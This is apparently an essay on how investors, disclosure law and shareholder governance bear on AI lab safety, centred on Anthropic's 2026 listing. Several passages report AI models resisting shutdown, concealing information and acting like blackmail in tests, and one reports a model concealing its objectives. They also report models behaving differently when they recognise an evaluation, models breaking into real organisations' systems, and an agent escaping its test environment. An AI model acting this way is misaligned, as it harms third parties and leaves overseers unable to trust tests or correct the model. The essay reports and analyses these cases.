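Scandals could have lowered labs' valuations even though the prices in the table rose. OpenAI's revenue grew by 77% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its models became far more capable. If investors would have valued it at $1.4 trillion without the incidents but settled on $1.25 trillion because of them, the incidents reduced its value by $150 billion, and the table would still show a large gain. The table also leaves out any company that a scandal ruined before it could raise money again, unless that company went to bankruptcy court.

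An event study deals with this by looking at a few days around the news instead of the months between funding rounds. Karpoff and his co-authors used one for pollution, measuring share prices over two days around the first press report. The researcher first estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market, and then calculates the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + β × M)

R is the return on the company's shares that day and M is the return on the market. The researcher estimates α and β from earlier months. β is how strongly the shares follow the market, and α is their average return when the market doesn't move. Suppose a lab worth $1.75 trillion has an α of zero and a β of 1.5. On the day a newspaper reveals an accident, the market falls by 1% and the lab's shares fall by 4%. The shares would normally have fallen by 1.5%, so the abnormal return is −2.5%, or about $44 billion.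 If investors expect legal penalties of $4 billion, the reputational penalty is the remaining $40 billion or so.

One such day is weak evidence, because technology shares often move by 2.5% for no clear reason. A good study of AI would need dozens of incidents. The researcher would choose them and set their dates before looking at any prices, and drop those that coincided with a model release or an earnings report.

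OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, so a researcher would have to look for a scandal's effect in the share prices of its owners. Microsoft holds about 23% of OpenAI, worth roughly $290 billion at the November price. Microsoft was worth $3.8 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so OpenAI made up less than 8% of its value. A scandal that cut OpenAI's value by 10% should lower Microsoft's share price by less than 0.8%, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary daily change.

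Investors can react quickly to bad news about AI. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% in one day in February 2023, after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement. But that error suggested that Alphabet's product was worse than its rivals', and it put nobody in danger. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so researchers can start to study whether a safety failure also makes a lab's share price fall.

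### Does caution cost money?

Investors could also punish a lab for being careful. Anthropic tested this twice in 2026.

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department, but refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to defence contractors. Anthropic sued, and its executives told the court that the government's actions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

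Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion earlier that February, and buyers in its November listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year before, according to figures Deutscher took from its filing. The refusal may even have attracted customers, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps within days. As with the scandals, nobody can say how much Anthropic would have been worth without the dispute, but a lab can evidently defy its government over how its models are used and still find eager investors.

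In April Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations for securing their own software, because it was unusually good at hacking. On 9 June the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, so customers who wanted that ability probably had no better alternative during the delay. A lab whose rivals already sold an equally good model would have lost more from the same delay.

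Warning publicly about AI's dangers seems to cost labs even less. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that, within two weeks around the start of June, both companies published warnings that AI was advancing too fast for regulators, released their most powerful models and filed to go public.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic hoped its listing would value it at $1.5 trillion. Deutscher reported that several existing investors thought this unrealistic, and that one suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion. Anthropic got the valuation it wanted. It increased the size of the offering and sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). This raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing. A further 147 million shares brought the total to the $93.5 billion mentioned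 earlier.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the $83 offer price, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion. They closed at $97.17, valuing it at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News. Investors who bought at the offer price had gained 17% by the close, while those who bought at the opening price had lost 13%. The main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so a rising market can't explain the demand.

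Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave a much lower valuation at the same closing price. The two valuations imply share counts of about 13.4 billion and 18 billion. The higher count probably includes shares Anthropic has promised to staff and others but not yet issued.

Buyers knew that Anthropic considered its technology dangerous, because its prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose existential risks to humanity (DMNews, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks needed more scrutiny before they became entangled with the public markets. David Sacks, an investor and Trump adviser who usually favours faster AI development, wanted the listing paused until someone investigated the claims of an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September with a warning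 about the company.

The buyers would probably have paid much the same price if they had believed the warning, so the price is weak evidence that they didn't. A saver who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years faces that risk whether or not she buys Anthropic's shares. Owning them makes a difference to her only in the other 95% of cases, when she is alive to spend the money. She would pay less for the shares if she saw a 5% chance that Anthropic alone would go bankrupt, because she could avoid that loss by buying something else.

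An individual saver, like each investor in Pinter's model, is too small to reduce the danger alone. DMNews similarly argues that investors can buy a share of AI's gains but that no one can pay to avoid its losses. Demand for Anthropic's shares is therefore very weak evidence of what investors think about existential risk.

### Why a lab may spend too little on safety

Businesses that build products on a lab's model are better placed than savers to demand safety, because accidents cost them money directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this case mathematically. In its setup, one provider supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency loses customers or pays a fine, but the provider is not directly liable.

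The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over a fee, each firm adds its own safety training, and finally the firms compete for customers. The provider's training helps every firm, but it suits each firm's needs less well than the firm's own training does. Tsoy writes the safety that a firm ends up with as:

S = k + n^ρ

Here k is the firm's own training, n is the provider's training, and ρ (between 0 and 1) measures how well the provider's training carries over to the firm's work. Each firm has a target for S and pays for any part of it that the provider hasn't already done.

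Competition pushes the target up, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. All the agencies respond to this incentive, so together they generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

The provider has a weaker incentive because it doesn't receive the full benefit of what it spends. Suppose one more round of safety training would save ten agencies $1 million each. If the provider can recover only half of that through higher fees, it will pay up to $5 million for training that is worth $10 million to its customers. When the firms also do some training of their own, the amount the provider chooses is:

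n = (m × s × ρ × λ / λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

There are m firms, and the provider recovers a share s of their savings. A unit of training costs a firm λ and the provider λₚ. Setting s to 1 in the same formula gives the amount that would be best for the industry as a whole.

To use invented numbers, suppose there are ten firms, ρ is 0.5, and training costs everyone the same. The best amount for the industry is (10 × 0.5)² = 25 units. A provider that recovers half of the savings chooses (10 × 0.5 × 0.5)² = 6.25 units, a quarter as much.

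If each firm's target is 8, the firms make up the difference:

| | Provider recovers half the savings | Best for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's training | 6.25 | 25 |
| What it is worth to each firm | 2.5 | 5 |
| Each firm's own training | 5.5 | 3 |
| Safety of each firm's product | 8 | 8 |
| Total training by everyone | 61.25 | 55 |

In this example, the provider's underinvestment wastes money, but the products are equally safe because the firms do the missing work themselves. Underinvestment can make products less safe when firms rely entirely on the provider for safety training.

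Tsoy considers a rule that sets a minimum safety level for the provider's model. Such a rule never reduces total investment in safety, though a very strict one could drive the provider out by making the business unprofitable. Tsoy's analysis assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. It covers errors that become less frequent with more training data, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and assumes firms care about these only to the extent that they lose money from them. Customers also can't make up for every kind of safety work a provider neglects. For example, the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face escaped from the lab's own test environment, where no customer could have added a safeguard.

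## What can investors find out about a lab's safety practices?

Most of a lab's investors can see no more of its test environment than its customers can. The lab's managers know far more about its safety work than the people who fund it. Economists call this information asymmetry, and it causes problems before and after an investment.

Before investing, an investor can't tell a careful lab from a careless one. In a hypothetical example, two labs look identical from outside, but the careful one is worth $100 billion and the careless one is worth $80 billion because it will probably have expensive accidents. An investor will offer about $90 billion for either. The careful lab's owners would lose $10 billion by selling at that price, so they may refuse, which leaves mostly careless labs looking for money. Economists call this adverse selection.

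Investors can't see whether a lab stays careful after they invest. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control future AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount. Investors can't tell from ordinary company accounts whether a lab has kept such a promise.

### Why safety is harder to check than revenue

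An auditor can compare a company's reported revenue with its invoices and bank deposits. There is no equivalent check for safety, partly because the worst accidents are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a risky lab has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a safer lab has a 0.1% chance. The risky lab still has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with 99% for the safer lab. An investor who initially thinks a lab is equally likely to be either kind should still see about a 48% chance that it is risky after ten clean years.

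Investors therefore depend on tests, most of which the labs run themselves. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic scored transcripts from its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model had internally treated a situation as a test and let that affect its behaviour. It found strong signs in 43% of them, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the results make it look safer than it is.

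Even the lab may not know what its models have done. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Two of the three victims hadn't known about the break-ins until Anthropic told them, according to Institutional Investor. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which the search had missed. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If an investor had asked about break-ins in spring 2026, Anthropic might have given a wrong answer in good faith.

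### What private investors see

A private company that wants to sell shares usually opens a data room, a secure collection of documents for prospective buyers. It typically contains accounts, large contracts and details of lawsuits. A buyer who is offering billions can ask for safety test results too, but no law requires the company to include them. Buyers also sign confidentiality agreements, so they can't share what they learn about a lab's safety.

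Smaller investors may struggle to learn even a lab's basic finances. When Anthropic was preparing to list, Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, tried to piece together Anthropic's accounts from public sources. The result, *Anthropic's S-1*, notes that Anthropic reportedly pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power under a contract that was disclosed in SpaceX's filing, not Anthropic's.

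### What the labs publish

Labs usually publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and safety test results. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). These documents contain far more about safety than a company's financial accounts do. But a system card comes out with the model, after the lab has decided to release it.

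Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models might have dangerous undetected aims. It concludes that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that if it did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. The report is unusually frank, but investors have no obvious way to judge how "somewhat likely" should affect a share price, or to compare it with a rival's report that uses different words and tests.

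A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangers call for which safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Investors can learn from the policy that the chief executive and a designated officer normally decide whether the risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). However, the lab can rewrite the policy. The August risk report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. An outsider can see that a threshold has changed, but can't easily tell whether the lab changed it because it had learned something or because the old one was inconvenient.

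### Reports to governments

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, makes some of these voluntary publications mandatory. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading.

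Investors won't see most of the incident reports, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymized summary each year. A shareholder may learn from it, for example, that labs lost control of their models nine times in a year, but not which labs did.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Under the code, developers of the most capable models agree to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, including why they consider its risks acceptable. The public gets at most a summary, so even a lab's largest shareholder may know much less about its safety than EU officials do.

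The US government also reviews some models before release, under a voluntary scheme. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained that the scheme's standards for judging a model's danger to national security were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). An investor who hears that a model passed this review doesn't know what standards it met.

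### Outside evaluators and employees

Outside evaluators know what to look for, and many have no stake in the lab's share price. Anthropic might never have found its fourth break-in if it hadn't been preparing material for METR. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. But private evaluators usually depend on the lab for access to its unreleased models and records, and outside tests can go wrong. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

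Employees often know about a problem long before anyone publishes it. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it. SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, though it doesn't give them a general right to brief investors.

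On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

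Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether OpenAI punished people for giving an evaluator information that it needed or enforced a rule that most companies have. Even if OpenAI is right, staff who are unsure what they may tell METR could decide to say less, and investors who rely on METR's findings would then learn less.

### How a stock market listing changes disclosure

A private American company can raise billions from funds and wealthy people without publishing a prospectus. A company that goes public must publish one, then report every quarter and disclose certain major events within four business days. Its chief executive and finance chief must certify its regular reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Lying to investors is illegal for private companies too, but a company that goes public also faces stricter liability for false statements in its prospectus.

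Shareholders can sue a company for leaving a danger out of its prospectus, but they rarely gain anything by suing it for listing too many, so its lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can. This weakens the argument by The State of AI, a news site, that liability for the prospectus makes Anthropic's warnings there more significant than its earlier public statements about AI risk.

The law makes it harder for companies to present something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet for describing security problems as a future risk after it had discovered a flaw in its Google+ social network. A lab whose models have broken into other companies' systems would therefore be unwise to describe such break-ins only as a risk.

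A listed company doesn't have to publish everything that investors would like to know. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a company's silence breaks the main American anti-fraud rule only if it makes something else the company said misleading. A lab might lawfully keep a worrying test result to itself if no specific rule required it to publish the result and its other statements weren't misleading without it.

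A stock market listing can also reduce what large investors learn in private. If a listed company gives one shareholder important information, it generally has to tell everyone, unless the shareholder agrees to keep it confidential. A shareholder who agrees usually can't trade the company's shares until the information is public, which is why many fund managers prefer not to be told.

### What Anthropic told its investors

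Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the regulator. The public first saw the document on 26 October, 24 days before the shares began trading. Its risk section contained 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Anthropic warned about loss of control, saying that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Claude models write a large and growing share of the company's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Anthropic told investors that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing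 their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, quotes the company as saying that a flaw in one model could pass into its successors, and that it might not notice its progress had sped up until afterwards.

According to DMNews, Anthropic said its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It also mentioned misuse for phishing, malware and attacks on infrastructure.

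Anthropic was most specific about what its models had already done. In tests, they had tried to resist shutdown, concealed information and behaved in ways that resembled blackmail. Anthropic also disclosed the four break-ins. In one, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals or trying to evade oversight.

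Investors still had to judge how likely a disaster was. The sentence about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" gives no probability, although Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Investors also had to guess how bad a test result would have to be before Anthropic delayed a model. According to Sharma, the company told them only that it decides case by case, and that its assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use.

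Commentators disagree about how candid Anthropic's S-1 was. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes an investment strategist who praised the transparency that American listing rules demand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal business. Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models can speed up the development of their successors, which gives investors who believe it a reason to worry about delay.

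Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic discusses rogue agents and lost jobs only as things that might cost Anthropic money. Chakravorti suggests that it publish a second document about the harms to everyone else. A prospectus exists to help people value shares, so it leaves out externalities, as the formula for risk-adjusted value does.

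### Senator Warren's letter

On 27 October Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei about the listing. She asked whether Anthropic's safety controls were keeping up with its models' abilities, and how raising money from the public would affect the risks. She also asked about spending commitments that Anthropic can't cancel, and how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no financial ties to it. She wanted answers by 3 November, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*).

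Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply to Warren. On 18 November, the day before trading began, she wrote that the company "fails to answer for the potential threats to Americans' retirements". Amodei's promise the next day to take as long as safety required came closest to a public answer, but it didn't address her financial questions.

A separate letter from three House Democrats might have produced more useful information. They asked Anthropic and four other companies to list every known case in which a model had escaped control or someone had bypassed its safeguards. They also asked to be told about new cases within 48 hours, or 24 hours if critical infrastructure was involved. If every lab had to publish such a list using the same definitions, investors could begin to compare the labs.

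### The questions investors could ask

Tomei and colleagues want labs to publish standardised information on topics such as how they divide their computing power and their adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This would help with adverse selection, because a careful lab could show buyers how it differs from a careless one. They acknowledge a trade-off with intellectual property, since a lab that explains exactly how it made a model safer may also help its rivals build a better one.

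Investors could get some of this information now by asking. Angelo Calvello, a consultant and pension fund trustee, complains in Institutional Investor that almost no private fund managers get questions from their clients about frontier AI safety. Calvello argues that pension funds would never lend money without checking the borrower's accounts, but that they have no similar check for the risk that a company's AI does something its developers didn't intend. They do ask about bias and privacy, which Calvello considers a separate kind of risk.

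Calvello suggests that clients ask who outside the company can verify its safety controls, how quickly the fund would learn that a control had failed, and whether anyone has the authority to stop a release and has ever used it. The last question is the most useful, because a lab can't answer it with a policy document. Anthropic could point to its decision in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

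Sharma proposes that before the board approves a launch, a lab's finance chief should calculate what a 90-day delay would cost. The calculation should cover computing bills, promises to customers, cash, financial forecasts and staff pay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the lab's promise to delay a dangerous model isn't very credible.

Anthropic would probably pass the cash part of this test easily. It had $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and about $131 billion in cash before its listing, according to Mowshowitz. If a 90-day delay cost it a fifth of one quarter's revenue, it would lose about $3.4 billion, less than 3% of its cash. The delay might do more harm by lowering its share price, which some staff's pay depends on, and by sending customers to a rival. A smaller lab with six months of cash left could fail the test on cash alone. Sharma's test could also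 backfire, because directors who see the cost of a delay written down may become less willing to order one.

### Caution or a cheaper share?

Better information might lead an investor to demand a lower price instead of more caution. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion, and a buyer discovers a 2% chance of an accident that would cost the lab $500 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the buyer offers 1% less. The lower price makes up for the expected loss, so the buyer doesn't need the lab to fix the problem.

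The existing owners bear the $10 billion loss from the lower price, so they would spend $4 billion on a repair if the next buyer could verify it. The lower price would then lead to more caution, even though the buyer never asked for any. But if the repair required a delay that cost $15 billion, the owners would rather accept the lower price. They would also ignore any damage that fell on other people.

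The information might even raise the price. A lab that reports that its model can break into well-defended networks warns investors of a danger but also tells them that the model is very capable. A buyer who thinks the lab can control access to the model may pay more.

Analysts consider a lab's governance when they value the company. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0. It said the filing could move the score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, depending on factors such as whether the founders would have control and whether the trust would keep its role. Such a score can change what an investor pays without changing how the lab tests its models. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that after the listing, analysts might also mark Anthropic down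 for being slow and too safe if OpenAI released a better model first.

The best evidence that disclosure to investors can make a company safer comes from mining. A 2010 American law required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the government already published those records. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared these mines with mines whose owners didn't have to do this. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% at the listed companies' mines, while the miners' productivity fell by just under 1%. The companies accepted this small loss of productivity to become safer, probably in part because they knew investors would see the figures. Government inspectors visit every mine and record violations under the same rules, but each AI lab still largely decides what to test and how to describe the results.

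## What powers do shareholders have over a lab?

Company law gives shareholders several powers they could use to change what a careless lab does, but at each leading lab somebody else can usually outvote them. The table lists these powers from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing a proposal | Holders of voting shares, after a waiting period | Nobody, while it stays private | Holders of voting shares | Holders of voting shares |
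| Choosing directors | A trust elects four and the founders' special share decides three | The OpenAI Foundation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Suing over a public benefit | Holders of $2 million of shares | Holders of 2% of the shares | Nobody | Nobody |
| Contract rights | Suppliers that also own shares | Large private investors | No private funding rounds | No private funding rounds |

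### Shareholder proposals

Shareholder proposals are the weakest power, because most don't bind the company even if they pass. For the 2026 meetings, shareholders could file one under American rules if they had owned $25,000 of voting shares for a year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. If the rules stay the same, somebody who bought Anthropic's shares on their first day of trading can file in November 2027 at the earliest.

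Shareholder proposals are much harder to pass than to file. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that Zuckerberg controls 60.8% of the votes at Meta, and Page and Brin control 52.9% at Alphabet. The founders own less than 20% of each company's economic value, but their special shares carry ten votes each. If Zuckerberg opposed a proposal and every other Meta shareholder voted for it, it would get 39.2% and fail.

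In 2026 shareholders asked Alphabet and Meta to give every share one vote. The proposal got 31.2% of the vote at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta. Most shareholders other than the founders supported it, but the founders' extra votes defeated it.

### The AI proposals of 2026

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta shareholders voted on more than ten AI proposals in 2026, the most so far. Average support was 7.6%, down from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024.

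The founders' votes make support at Alphabet and Meta look lower than it was among everyone else. If the founders voted against a proposal, support among the other shareholders was roughly:

e = s / (1 − f)

Alphabet's founders hold about 52.9% of the votes, which leaves 47.1% for the other shareholders. A proposal with 12.3% support therefore had the backing of about 26% of the other votes (12.3 / 47.1). The true figure is probably a little higher, because some of the other shareholders don't vote.

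| What the proposal asked for | Company | Reported support | Estimated support without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assessment of the risks from using outside data unethically in AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| The same | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| A report on how AI and data centres affect the company's emissions targets | Amazon | 18.4% | Founder has no extra votes |
| A similar report | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
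| A similar report | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| Formal responsibility for AI oversight for the board's audit committee | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

The estimates leave out the founders' votes. If the founders had kept one vote per share, the data proposal would have received about 21% to 26% of the vote at each company.

The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative American group, filed the data proposal. It wanted the companies to consider risks to "public welfare" as well as to their own finances, but only risks from how they obtain and use data. At Amazon, a proposal for a workers' advisory council on AI got almost no votes.

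None of the AI proposals Glass Lewis describes addressed catastrophic risk, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The audit committee proposal came closest, since a committee with formal responsibility for AI might at least hear about such dangers. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless the filer has found a clear problem and a sensible solution. It also suggests investors may have worried about overloading audit committees.

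Some very large investors have supported shareholder proposals on AI. In February 2024, Norway's sovereign fund and the British asset manager Legal & General voted for one at Apple. The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, had proposed that Apple report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The proposal lost with 37.5% of the vote, far more than any of the 2026 proposals in the table received. But Apple has no founder with special voting shares, and a report on ethical guidelines costs much less than a delayed product.

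### The regulator stops reviewing exclusions

A company can leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot for certain reasons, for example because it concerns the company's ordinary business. Companies used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, whether they agreed that a proposal could be left off. If the staff disagreed, the company usually let shareholders vote. In November 2025 the SEC announced that its staff would stop reviewing most of these requests for the coming season.

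Amazon's ballot changed the most. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude 12 shareholder proposals, counting all subjects. The SEC staff agreed with Amazon on five, the filers withdrew three, and shareholders voted on the other four. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and shareholders voted on none of them. At the 2025 rate, they would have voted on two or three.

Alphabet filed one exclusion notice in 2025 and one in 2026, while Meta filed two in 2025 and none in 2026. Founders who can defeat any proposal have less reason to keep proposals off the ballot. Shareholders can still sue a company that excludes their proposal, but a lawsuit can easily cost more than the $2,000 in shares that some of them own.

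### Can a losing proposal change a company?

Directors sometimes respond to a proposal even when it loses the vote. The shareholders who filed it may also withdraw it because the company has offered them a meeting or a promise, so counting votes understates what proposals achieve. At Exxon, pressure from BlackRock led to meetings between directors and shareholders, though nobody took control of the board.

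The best-known shareholder votes on AI concerned Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software. In May 2019 Amazon's shareholders voted on whether the company should stop selling the software to governments until the board had considered the risk to human rights. Only 2.4% voted yes. A second proposal, for an independent study of the risks, got about 27%. In June 2020 Amazon banned the police from using Rekognition for a year, and it later extended the ban.

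The proposals kept the subject in front of Amazon's directors but probably weren't the main reason the company acted. It acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, two days after IBM announced that it was leaving the facial recognition business. The SEC's withdrawal also weakens the position of filers who want to negotiate, because a company that can simply exclude a proposal has less reason to offer them anything.

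### Votes on directors

Directors can dismiss the chief executive and stop a product, so the power to choose directors matters more than a vote on a report. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders have enough votes to decide every contested board election. At OpenAI, the Foundation alone chooses the directors.

Anthropic's shareholders elect three of its seven directors in a general vote, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. A company belonging to the co-founders holds 50.1% of that vote through a single Class F share, and all the ordinary voting shares together carry the rest. Anthropic told investors that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

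The one exception is when no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote their special share. Its votes then follow the split among the ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Suppose three founders support a proposal for more safety testing, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the ordinary votes favour the proposal, it passes with 60% overall. Outside shareholders could therefore decide a question that divided the founders, although each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares.

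The special share disappears if fewer than three founders remain at their company for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then decide the general vote, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could no longer replace all of their elected directors in a single year.

Investors seem willing to buy shares with little power. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with several classes have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. This helps explain why few investors stay away, but it doesn't show that founder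 control improves returns, because companies with better prospects may find it easier to refuse votes to investors.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The other four seats on Anthropic's board belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explained that it would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board.

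In October 2026 the trust's four members were the security expert Richard Fontaine, the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil Shah, who works in global health. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

#### A majority with a weak point

The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is not fully secure, because the trust needs further approval for one of the four. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that a committee of Anthropic's board can reject the trust's choice for this seat and let the company's employees decide. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct.

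Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the committee. If the founders' three directors voted with a director the employees preferred, they would outvote the trust's directors four to three. This is presumably what Mowshowitz means when he writes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help.

One of the trust's seats was also empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that a director elected by the trust resigned in May and that nobody had replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie. The seat was still empty when Anthropic published its prospectus later that month, so the trust had the right to a majority but hadn't used it.

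#### What the trust can stop

According to Anthropic's filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would usually have to persuade the directors or replace some of them.

They have a more direct power when Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model mainly on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar dangers. Anthropic's safety policy then requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report, according to Sharma. This is a useful check on the excuse that a rival would do it anyway, though Anthropic can rewrite the policy.

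#### Who can enforce or end the trust

Sharma reports that if the trustees stopped doing their job, outside shareholders could sue to enforce the trust agreement, but they would need to have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and to keep that stake until the case ended. The calculation leaves out the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own.

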